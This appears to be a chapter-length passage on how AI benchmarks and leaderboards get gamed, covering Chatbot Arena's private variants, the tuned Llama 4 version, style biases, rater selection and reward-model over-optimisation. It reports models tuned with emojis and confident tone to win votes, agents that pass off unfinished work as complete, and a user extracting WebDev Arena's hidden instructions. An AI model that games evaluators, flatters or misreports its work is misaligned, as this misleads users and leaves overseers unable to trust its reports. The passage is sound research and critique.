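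Whether training on one task can put a model in first place depends on how the leaderboard combines the scores. Suppose the leading model gets 72 per cent on each of ten tasks. Its rival gets 70 per cent on nine of them and 20 on the tenth, for an average of 65. If the rival's developer trains it on the tenth task and its score there rises to 100, its average becomes 73 and it moves into first place. But if the leaderboard counts how many tasks each model wins, the rival stays behind because it wins only one of the ten.

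Gordienko and colleagues did the calculation for all 22 models on a leaderboard for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and all 4,507 models on one for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. The table gives the number of tasks the median model would need.

| How the leaderboard combines scores | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
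| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority of tasks against each rival | 29 | 12 |
| Average share of models equalled or beaten on each task | 44.5 | 22 |

The last method, mean win rate, is the hardest to manipulate because a huge gain on one task counts no more than narrowly overtaking the models ahead. But a model's win rate depends on which other models are on the leaderboard, so adding a few weak ones can change the order at the top. Partly for this reason, HELM, the project that ran the MMLU tests, switched from mean win rate to average scores for a newer leaderboard in 2025.

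These figures describe a typical model, which may be far from first place, and a developer whose model is already close needs fewer tasks. On MMLU with average scores, 14 per cent of the models could reach the top by training on five subjects or fewer, but this figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 22 models. Real developers would probably need more tasks than Gordienko and colleagues calculate, because leaked data might raise a score only partly and make the model worse at other tasks. The researchers measure how easily someone could cheat and do not provide evidence that anyone did.

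### The rebuilt ImageNet test

By 2019, researchers had been competing on the same ImageNet photographs for almost ten years, and many had tuned their methods directly on the images used for scoring. If repeated tuning makes a test unreliable, it should have done so here. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new test set. They collected images of a similar age from the original source, the photo-sharing site Flickr, hired online workers to check the labels using the original instructions, and selected 10,000 images. They then tested a wide range of older and newer models on the new set.

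Every model did worse on the new test, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. But the order hardly changed, and the newer models kept their whole lead. AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5 to 44.0 per cent accuracy, and the best model fell from 82.9 to 72.2, so the gap between them grew from 26.4 points to 28.2. If researchers had merely learned the quirks of the old images, the gap should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues got a similar result for CIFAR-10, a smaller image test that far more people had the resources to tune on.

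They concluded that the new images were slightly harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a reason in how the replication had matched new images to old ones, which was by the share of workers who agreed that a picture fitted its label. With few workers per picture, some confusing pictures scored high by luck and went into the new test, much as in the winner's curse. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues could explain all but about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy.

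Kaggle's contests provide similar evidence. During a contest, people see their scores on one part of the test data, but a separate part, used only once, decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared results on the two parts in more than a hundred contests and found little evidence that contestants had adapted much to the part used for the scores they saw.

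Moritz Hardt, who studies benchmarks at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, uses results like these to defend competition on benchmarks. He accepts most of the usual complaints, including that benchmarks encourage gaming and narrow research goals. Under statistical theory, researchers should lock the test data away, but they put it online for everyone. "Benchmarks are the mistake that made machine learning," he writes. He thinks they worked because the rankings held up even though the scores did not. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

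Hardt and Avrim Blum suggested part of the explanation in 2015. People mostly look only at whether a new version beats the best one so far, so they learn much less about the test than the person with 100 sets of random guesses, who uses every score.

The ImageNet replication is strong evidence against the idea that competition for credit makes a measure worthless. Researchers and companies competed hard on ImageNet, and the winners really were better at recognising images. But a ranking can be accurate while the field neglects everything the test leaves out. The replication couldn't reveal this neglect because it used the same kinds of photographs and the same scoring rule.

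### Why language models strain the defence

ImageNet contestants normally trained on the same pictures, so the method with the better score was usually the better method. Language model developers each use their own training data, and many keep it secret. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) lists conditions under which a test score is a good estimate of performance on new examples. The first is that the test data are independent of the model. Some dependence is tolerable, as ImageNet showed, but outsiders can't judge how much there is if they don't know what the model was trained on.

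Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the effect of preparation without seeing the training data. They compared 56 base models, some trained before November 2023 and others trained later, when developers had begun to describe practices such as adding question-and-answer material to pretraining. For the same amount of computing power, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the gap almost disappeared.

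The newer models seem to have learned how to take multiple-choice tests, and memorised questions probably don't explain the gap. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no clear advantage when the evaluation didn't use a multiple-choice format. The advantage appeared when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as multiple choice.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with models that developers had trained to reason about mathematics. In the published scores, the reasoning models beat the base model by 27 points on average. Wang and Heckel then trained all the models, including the base model, by reinforcement learning, first on one problem with its answer and then on the test questions without answers. In the second stage, they rewarded a model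 for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. After this training, the gap nearly vanished. The scores were almost the same when they trained the models on half of the test questions and tested them on the other half, which suggests that the result did not depend on training on the same questions used for testing.

One group of models, trained on answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead. So further training can add real ability, and giving models equal preparation helps to distinguish that ability from familiarity with the test. The main experiments used small models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest ones.

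Hardt compares the problem to choosing between a weaker student who prepared well for an exam and a stronger one who didn't. Which is better depends on the purpose of the comparison. A customer who needs mathematics done today should pick the model that does it best, regardless of how it was trained. But a researcher testing whether a new training method works, or a committee deciding who deserves credit for one, needs to know how much of the score came from preparation for the test.

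Unequal preparation can also distort the rankings that Hardt's defence relies on. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) report in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* that even benchmarks for similar skills rank language models in contradictory orders. They found that the rankings agree much more when every model has had the same preparation before testing, and they recommend making this standard practice.

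Researchers would then gain little from training a model for a particular benchmark, since rival models would get the same training before the ranking. But the evaluator must be able to train every model in the comparison, and the companies with the most capable models mostly don't release the parameters. Suitable training data is also expensive or unavailable for many tasks. And because customers use a model as the company released it, the company still has good reason to prepare it for the tasks customers will try first.

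## Chatbot Arena and the behaviour that wins votes

A company can train its model to please the people who grade a test even if it can't see the test in advance. On Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched in 2023, a visitor types in a question, reads the answers of two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site has no fixed questions or answer key.

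Chatbot Arena soon became one of the industry's most closely watched rankings. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that billions of dollars of investment now depended on its scores. It is the leaderboard that Chen's researchers hoped to climb for a promotion and that Altman wanted OpenAI to top. The project has become a company, LMArena, now called Arena. Surge AI, Chen's firm and a fierce critic of the leaderboard, reports that an investor put in $100 million at a valuation of $600 million.

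### What a lead of 100 points means

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, the formula that reward models use, on the scale familiar from chess:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. A computer finds the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most probable. If A leads by 100 points, the power of ten is $10^{-0.25}$, or about 0.56, so A's chance of winning a vote is 1/1.56, or 64 per cent.

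The gaps at the top are usually smaller than that. In a copy of the leaderboard that Willison posted in April 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 1439 points and OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o had 1407. By the formula, voters would prefer Gemini over ChatGPT-4o about 55 times in 100. ChatGPT-4o shared second place with three other models because their margins of error overlapped.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, searched 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes for the ones that most affected the ranking. Reversing three carefully chosen votes put a different model first, although random changes hardly affected the order. Changing a ranking beyond the margin of error took about 13 times as many votes on average across their datasets. Still, a company that wants to announce first place has reason to care about very small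 gains.

Arena ratings and reward models use the same formula, so Arena votes can also be used directly as preference data for a reward model. One unit of reward then corresponds to about 174 rating points.

### Private variants and unequal data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* examined who benefits from this. Several of its authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on Chatbot Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared less often than its rivals. They combined records of about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025, with 5,800 comparisons they collected from the site themselves.

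"The Leaderboard Illusion" identified 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025 and 10 that Google tested, but none from a university. Meta's total was 43 including the separate leaderboard for questions about images. Companies saw the variants' scores privately and could choose which one to release. The abstract of the NeurIPS version attributes the 27 variants to "one provider" without naming Meta.

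To see how far luck alone can move a score on the real leaderboard, the researchers entered one small Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The researchers also entered two versions of a larger model, both of which did well in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The margins of error were around 20 points either way and overlapped within each pair, so even the second gap may be partly luck.

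Private tests also give companies data. A company that runs its own model receives every question the site sends to it, whereas developers whose models run on someone else's computers can often request only a fifth of theirs. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the site's questions rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent. The researchers estimate that Google had received 19.2 per cent of all the data, OpenAI 20.4 per cent, and 41 fully open-source models 8.9 per cent between them. Old questions also help developers prepare models for new ones, because users repeat some of them. About 7 per cent of the questions from December 2024 came up again word for word in January.

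The researchers then measured how much training on the data could improve a model. They trained three copies of a small Cohere model in the same way, except that Arena conversations made up 0, 30 or 70 per cent of the examples. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, with GPT-4o judging each copy's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

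| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30 per cent | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70 per cent | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112 per cent in relative terms, but the models did no better on MMLU. Arena conversations replaced other training material, including mathematics and code, so some of the gain may come from more practice at ordinary chat. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can make a model much better at answering Arena-style questions without raising its score on a general test of knowledge.

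### Arena's reply

Arena disputed much of this and was right on several points. No people voted in the training experiment, so the 112 per cent figure doesn't measure a gain on Chatbot Arena itself. ArenaHard's rankings normally have a 98.6 per cent correlation with the site's, but that correlation could weaken once developers train for ArenaHard.

Arena also rejected the claim that private testing could add 100 points to a score. That number came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen how much the variants differed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* is also inconsistent about the gain, giving about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each. A model with an 11-point lead wins about 51.6 per cent of votes, and Arena expected even this gain to disappear as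 new votes came in after the release.

Arena and *The Leaderboard Illusion* disagree about the share of open models mostly because they define "open" differently. Arena objected that open models made up 40.9 per cent of the total, not 8.8 per cent. The paper counts models whose parameters are public separately from fully open-source ones, and its figures for the two groups add up to 38.6 per cent.

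Arena responded to the charge of favouritism by saying that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. It had helped Cohere test nine, counting image models. This response addresses secrecy better than inequality, because a university group rarely has 27 variants to test.

Fresh votes remove luck from a score, but not a real difference between variants. If a company tests 27 versions and voters like the ninth because it is more cheerful, it will keep its lead through another million votes. Arena welcomed this, writing that a good benchmark should help people find the best model. Whether the ninth version deserves to win, though, depends on what the voters are rewarding. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response didn't address the choice among dozens of variants. He wanted the leaderboard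 to state how many versions a company had tried and what the others had scored.

### Length, lists and good cheer

In *Does style matter?* (2024), the leaderboard's organisers, then called LMSYS, tried to separate an answer's content from its style. They added four terms to the Bradley-Terry formula, for the differences between two answers in length and in the number of headings, bold phrases and lists. They divided each difference by the two answers' combined total, so a 20-token difference counts as 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20.

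After rescaling the four measures to make them comparable, they estimated an effect of 0.249 for length and no more than 0.031 for any kind of formatting. An otherwise evenly matched model would win 56 per cent of the votes with one extra unit of length, and just under 51 per cent with one extra unit of lists. When they left length out of the calculation, the effect of lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent appeal of lists probably comes from the length of the answers that contain them.

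Adding the four terms to the formula changed some ranks a lot. With them, a model's rating estimates how it would do if its answers looked like its rivals'.

| Model | Rank on all questions, before and after | Rank on hard questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16, 10 | 14, 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6, 11 | 4, 11 |
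| Grok-2-mini | 6, 18 | 5, 13 |

In a later analysis, Arena added emojis and tone to the features it studied. It had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sort answers into five categories, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time, the same win rate as a model with a 100-point lead in Arena score. Neutral answers, which were calm and factual, lost to every other tone except the mildly negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54 per cent of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them and enjoy the insults.

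These win rates don't prove that cheerfulness wins votes, because newer models may be both more cheerful and more capable. Arena's regression, which controls for each model's strength, also found that a positive tone helped, but it isn't an experiment either. A long answer may be better because it shows the working, in which case adjusting for length takes away credit that the model earned. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials, and a simple one would be to show voters the same answer with and without emojis.

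The adjustment also covers only the traits someone has thought to count, which don't include unjustified confidence or flattery. Surge AI describes a comparison in which one answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan's area is about 64 square inches and the rectangular one's is 117. The voter chose the wrong answer, and Surge believes this was because it looked more confident.

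Surge, which sells a rival kind of rating, checked 500 Chatbot Arena votes and disagreed with 52 per cent of them. That figure doesn't by itself show that the rankings are wrong, because careless mistakes unrelated to which model wrote the answer would mostly cancel out over thousands of votes. But a shared taste for long or confident answers would skew the rankings, because it always helps the same models.

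### The two versions of Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in early April 2025. A version called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental came second on Chatbot Arena, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many people assumed it was the model they could download. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users soon noticed that the official version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one on the leaderboard.

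On 8 April LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. In a statement that Willison reproduced, it said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd.

The tuning shaped the experimental version's answers. Surge AI reports that when someone asked it "what time is it?", it produced bulleted options with bold text and emojis and never gave a simple answer. A chatbot with no clock could have said in one sentence that it didn't know. The experimental version dropped in Arena's rankings when Arena adjusted them for emojis and tone as well as formatting.

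Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, soon confirmed on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that the tuning was deliberate. In an extract on Willison's blog, he said it was "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version that could be "way at the top", and that the released model had no such tuning. He also complained that leaderboards like Chatbot Arena often test things that ordinary people don't do with Meta's products.

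If his account is right, the behaviour that won votes never reached most of Meta's users. The case is good evidence that a laboratory can train a model to suit voters' taste, but much weaker evidence that Chatbot Arena changes the chatbots people use, because Meta built one model to show voters and released another.

Meta also denied an accusation that it had trained Llama 4 on test sets. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports him as saying that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This doesn't contradict Meta's denial, because a company can pick the model that scores best on each test without training any of them on the questions. LeCun isn't an ideal witness, because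 he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama and was leaving after disagreements about the company's direction.

He gave more detail about the consequences, saying that Zuckerberg was very upset, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation, and that many people had left. So a high rank that outsiders recognise as misleading can apparently damage careers as well as advance them. None of these accounts establishes whether the team tuned the model out of ambition or on executives' orders.

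### Contractors for a coding leaderboard

In July 2025 Business Insider reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had asked contractors to help raise the rank of its model Grok on WebDev Arena. On this sister leaderboard to Chatbot Arena, two models each build a small web application from the same request and a visitor picks the better one. The report is evidence that the company wanted a higher rank, but it shows a commercial motive more clearly than any researcher's ambition.

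Training for WebDev Arena would also teach a model the site's own conventions. When Willison tried the site in December 2024, he asked for a tool that didn't use React, a popular library for building web pages. Both models used React anyway. He then got them to display the site's hidden instructions, which told them to build everything with React. A model trained to win there would become good at building attractive React applications, and perhaps less attentive to users who ask for something else.

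### Do votes record what people want?

Many people like headings, a friendly tone and a full explanation. A chatbot exists to be useful to them, so they are arguably the best judges of its answers. The votes may not be wrong just because a professor finds the winning answers vulgar. LMSYS made a milder version of this point when it wrote that people care about how something is said as well as what is said.

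Voters do seem to care about substance. ChatGPT-4o-latest was first both before and after the style adjustment. In a draft paper, Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, estimates that improvements in models' intelligence account for 61 per cent of the average user's gain from better language models, and 71 per cent of the gain for coding.

But people may vote for one model and then choose another for their work. On 30 April 2025 Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 20th on Chatbot Arena. Willison showed that in the same week it ranked first for the month on OpenRouter, a service through which programmers and companies send work to many models. OpenRouter's customers pay for what they use and find out later whether it worked. Its ranking is also flawed, since it counts the volume of text and one large customer could shift it. Even so, the gap of 19 places suggests that people judge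 a model differently when they have to rely on its answers.

The voters aren't representative of users either. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes them as leaning towards software developers. In a sample of 33,000 conversations from the site, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. The site also capped questions at 12,000 characters, which excluded anyone who wanted help with a long document.

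An average can also hide disagreement among voters. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 people who had voted at least 25 times. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the average correlation between these personal rankings and the overall one was 0.43 with the chess-style method and only 0.04 with Bradley-Terry.

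The data don't fully support Gârbacea and colleagues' conclusion that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most individuals. Their participants had asked an average of about 59 different questions each, while 20 models can be paired in 190 ways. Personal rankings based on so few votes would look erratic even if everyone had the same taste. The result is also hard to interpret because applying a different formula to the same votes changes it from 0.43 to 0.04.

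The votes are probably a fair record of which answer a visitor prefers on first reading, which may be enough for a poem or a joke. The café owner with the weak business plan can tell at once which answer is more pleasant, but won't know which was better until the café has been open for some months, long after voting.

### New rules and new measures

LMArena changed its rules after the criticism. Under its May 2025 policy, if the site had tested more than ten models in parallel before release, it treated the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The company also promised to publish a list of retired models and all the votes behind the leaderboard. Since September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it has marked the score of any model that began as an anonymous entry as preliminary until the model has enough new votes.

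Arena's rules now address what Meta did. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, requires a company that wants a score before release to confirm in writing that the model on the site is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* had asked for two further changes, a limit of perhaps three private variants per company and the publication of every score. Arena hasn't adopted either. A later version of its rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several variants and see the results privately, and Arena still gives them the conversations to help them improve their models. Arena has also become a little less open, as it now promises to release only part of its data. A company can therefore still use the site to find out which variant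 voters like best, as long as it then releases that variant. If this rule had applied in April 2025, Meta would have had to choose between giving its customers the emoji-filled version and accepting a lower rank. The rule makes the leaderboard less misleading, but it also makes vote-winning behaviour more likely to reach the models that people use.

Chatbot Arena was still ranking the newest models in late 2026. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* records that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 joined the text leaderboard on 19 November. But Arena now measures more than votes. In June it launched Agent Arena, which ranks models on the tasks they carry out in real sessions, using signals such as whether the user complains, tries again or downloads the result.

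These measures have needed fixing too. One scored how well a model recovered after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and one that made none earned nothing. In September 2026, Arena changed the calculation to count every turn it can judge.

In October Arena added an Alignment Index, which ranks models by how often they do things like act without permission or pass off unfinished work as complete. The index first relied on users' complaints, but Arena changed this in November because users often don't notice such failures. If someone asks an agent to turn all their notes into slides and it covers seven points out of eight, they may well thank it. Language models from several laboratories now read each sampled session in full, and Arena records a failure when most of them agree there was one. Developers may learn to please these judges as they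 learned to please the voters, but a cheerful tone and emojis shouldn't make up for missing work.

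## Whose judgement enters the preference data

Anyone can vote on Chatbot Arena, but the preference data behind the first chatbots came from much smaller groups of people whom researchers recruited, paid and instructed. By choosing these raters and telling them what to look for, researchers can put their own standards into a model without writing any of its answers.

### OpenAI's forty contractors

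OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and the data company Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers chose them. Candidates flagged passages that might upset people and ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared the results with their own. The researchers also marked candidates' replies to delicate prompts out of seven and asked for which topics and groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. There was no strict pass mark, but the researchers looked for about 75 per cent agreement with their own judgements and an average of six out of seven for the replies.

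The contractors worked from detailed written instructions, and researchers used a shared chat room to answer their questions about awkward cases. Ouyang and colleagues write that, as a result, "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

The screening may have mattered less than the instructions. The selected contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, while a second group, hired from the same companies without screening, agreed 77 per cent of the time. So the screening doesn't seem to have made the team unusually like-minded, though these figures don't measure how often the second group would have agreed with the researchers.

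One instruction to contractors probably made InstructGPT hedge more. The researchers had told them to reward humility about what one knows, and suspect that contractors therefore favoured answers that hedged, which the reward model then learned to score highly. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there were too many unpredictable factors and listed several possible outcomes, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode.

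The researchers also told contractors to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled the training data. For the final evaluation they reversed the order, because truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about. They did not put harmlessness first in training because that would have meant deciding when the model should refuse a request, which they left to later work.

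### Anthropic's crowdworkers

The same year, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic instead mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, because they wanted to test a training method rather than define good behaviour (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). They recruited American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and found that about 20 people had produced roughly 80 per cent of the data. They kept the workers who had the most sophisticated and varied conversations with the model, guessing that people who write well also judge well.

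The researchers therefore still chose the raters, but based on their writing rather than their opinions. When the researchers later checked, they agreed with the raters only about 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers. A rater who shared the researchers' view on 26 per cent of the comparisons and guessed on the rest would also reach 63 per cent.

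Bai and colleagues told raters that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check many facts. Raters often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work, though a link takes seconds to test. So a reward model trained on such choices would probably learn little about errors that take an hour to find.

Bai and colleagues call their agreement rate poor compared with other projects. A low rate looks bad in a paper, so researchers who want reviewers' approval have some reason to select raters who will produce a higher one. This is an inference, as neither team mentions such a motive. Whether a low rate is a fault also depends on what the raters were meant to do.

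### Three jobs a rater might have

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. First, raters may extend the designers' judgement, answering as the designers would if they had time to read everything. Designers can then overrule a rater whenever they disagree. Second, raters may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community believes, and a designer who ignores good evidence is likely to be wrong. Third, raters may have authority, like members of a small legislature. Their decision then counts because they represent the population, even if the designers think it is mistaken.

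The right raters for the café owner's business plan depend on the role they are meant to play. A team that wants to extend its own judgement should hire people who agree with it about how to deliver bad news. If it wants evidence about whether the plan will work, it should hire people who have run cafés. If it wants to give the public authority over how chatbots speak to people, it needs a representative sample and has to accept the result, even if the people sampled prefer encouragement.

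Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension and Anthropic's project as evidence, though neither fits its category perfectly. OpenAI asked contractors to ensure that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, but did not make clear whose idea of harm to apply. One contractor might apply company policy, another her own conscience and a third what she thought most people believed. Coyne suspects that such confusion partly explains why raters so often disagree. He also criticises Anthropic for keeping a chat channel with its raters, which he thinks diluted their independent judgement. This criticism may be too harsh, because Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to check that pay was fair and to hear about problems.

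Coyne worries most that a company could say its raters had decided what was acceptable when its own staff had selected, coached and overruled them. The raters would then seem responsible for harmful answers they never had the power to prevent. Replacing raters with a language model doesn't remove the problem. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model judges answers by a list of principles that somebody still has to write.

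### How one dataset reaches many models

Anthropic published its comparisons as a dataset. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) reports that by 2024 people had downloaded it at least 109,200 times and used it to train more than 156 models. The preferences of a fairly small group of crowdworkers thus influenced many models whose developers had never met them.

Many new teams skip human raters and use a language model's judgements or a reward model that somebody else has trained, mainly because new preference data is expensive. Lambert writes that collecting it costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Data companies also give priority to large or famous customers, and their standard contracts often forbid publishing the data they deliver. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human preference data along with the methods they used to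 collect it.

A shared dataset also makes research easier to compare, because if two groups try different training methods on the same data, any difference in the results is more likely to come from the methods. Reviewers already know the dataset and are unlikely to ask who the raters were. Koch and colleagues thought researchers chose famous benchmarks partly because using them makes work look legitimate. The same is probably true of preference datasets, although their study didn't cover them.

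Reusing old preference data is convenient but reduces quality. Lambert explains that preference data works best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because models differ in how they write. The answers in Anthropic's dataset came mostly from its own models of 2021 and 2022. A researcher who cared only about the resulting chatbot would probably want new comparisons, but the old ones can be downloaded in minutes, which helps a researcher who needs a publishable result by the next deadline.

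### What audits found

Obi and colleagues tried to measure which human values such datasets contain. They drew up seven categories from philosophy and ethics journals, and five researchers assigned one category to each of 6,501 conversations from Anthropic's data. They then trained a small language model to do the same for the whole dataset and for two others, and it was right about 80 per cent of the time. For Anthropic's data, they separately classified the answers that raters had chosen and those they had rejected.

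| Value | Share of chosen answers | Share of rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 1.76% | 1.76% |

Obi and colleagues conclude that the data favour information over social and civic values, but their audit reflects what people asked more than which values the raters preferred. A reward model learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, and here the two columns are almost identical. A question about where to get a flu vaccination, for example, counted as information seeking whichever answer won. The small share for justice still matters, because a reward model with few examples of a subject has little basis for scoring answers about it.

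The audit also found chosen answers that nobody should want a chatbot to imitate, such as a joking reply to someone who asked how to make society worse for women. The rater may not have liked the reply. Lambert points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, and both can be bad.

In another audit, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) checked whether raters were consistent by looking for people who had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 to the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help. In PluriHarms, a dataset of judgements about harmful requests, one rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. When two requests had the same meaning,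 about one rater in six scored them more than 30 points apart.

In PluriHarms, such errors did not cancel out over many raters, as random errors largely would. On average, the less consistent half of the raters judged requests to be about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of requests.

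The remaining raters weren't necessarily right. Someone who scores nearly every request between 90 and 100 has little room to contradict herself, so the scale's upper limit may explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing inconsistent raters leads to a better reward model. But the result shows how much a researcher can change by cleaning the data. A rule that looks like routine quality control altered nearly one verdict in five and made the dataset stricter.

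These audits cover public datasets. The big companies treat their own preference data as a competitive advantage, according to Lambert, so outsiders can't check whether ChatGPT's raters are any more consistent.

### Ranking the reward models

Reward models have their own leaderboards. The best known is RewardBench, which Ai2 released in 2024. Each test item contains a prompt, a good answer and a worse one, and a reward model gets the item right if it scores the good answer higher. Random guessing would get half of them right. The test is quick to run and produces a single public number, so researchers can earn the same kind of credit from it as from other benchmarks.

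But a reward model's purpose is to train another model, and accuracy on fixed pairs is an imperfect guide to how well it does that. In 2025, Noam Razin and colleagues at Princeton proved that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train another model poorly if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers that model tends to write.

Suppose a chatbot responds to the café plan with praise, a mixed verdict or a frank warning, each a third of the time. Reward model A ranks them correctly but scores them 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Reward model B gives praise 0.5, the mixed verdict 0 and the warning 2, so it ranks one of the three pairs wrongly. A would beat B on a leaderboard. But training with A raises the share of frank warnings only from 33 to 37 per cent, while training with B raises it to 74 per cent, according to the formula for idealised training with a $\beta$ of 1. A developer could make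 up for the small gaps between A's scores by training harder for high scores, but that would also magnify A's mistakes on other questions.

Ai2 found a similar limit when it tested a harder version of RewardBench in 2025. A reward model's score was a good guide to how well the model could pick the best of several finished answers. The score was less reliable for reinforcement learning, where a highly ranked reward model could do badly if it came from a different model family from the chatbot being trained. A high rank is useful evidence, but a team still has to try the reward model on its own chatbot. That takes far more computing power than the leaderboard's test, and the results don't count towards a place on the leaderboard.

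### When the score rises and quality falls

Training against even a good reward model can go too far, which is called over-optimisation. Suppose raters usually preferred answers with one caveat to answers with none. The reward model may learn that caveats are good in general. At first, training on its scores makes an overconfident chatbot more careful. Later the chatbot produces answers with six caveats, which the reward model scores even higher, although no rater ever saw such answers.

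Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it by letting a large reward model stand in for human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised answers against the small ones, and watched what happened to the large one's scores. When they picked the best of many answers, true quality followed a simple curve:

$$\text{gain in true quality} = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far the optimised answers have moved from what the model originally wrote. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. With invented values of 1 for $a$ and 0.1 for $b$, the gain is 0.9 at a distance of 1, peaks at 2.5 at a distance of 5, and falls to zero at a distance of 10. Reinforcement learning gave a slightly different curve with a similar rise and fall. Bai and colleagues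 found that the reward model's own score rises roughly linearly with $d$ for much of training, so a team can't tell from that score that it has passed the peak.

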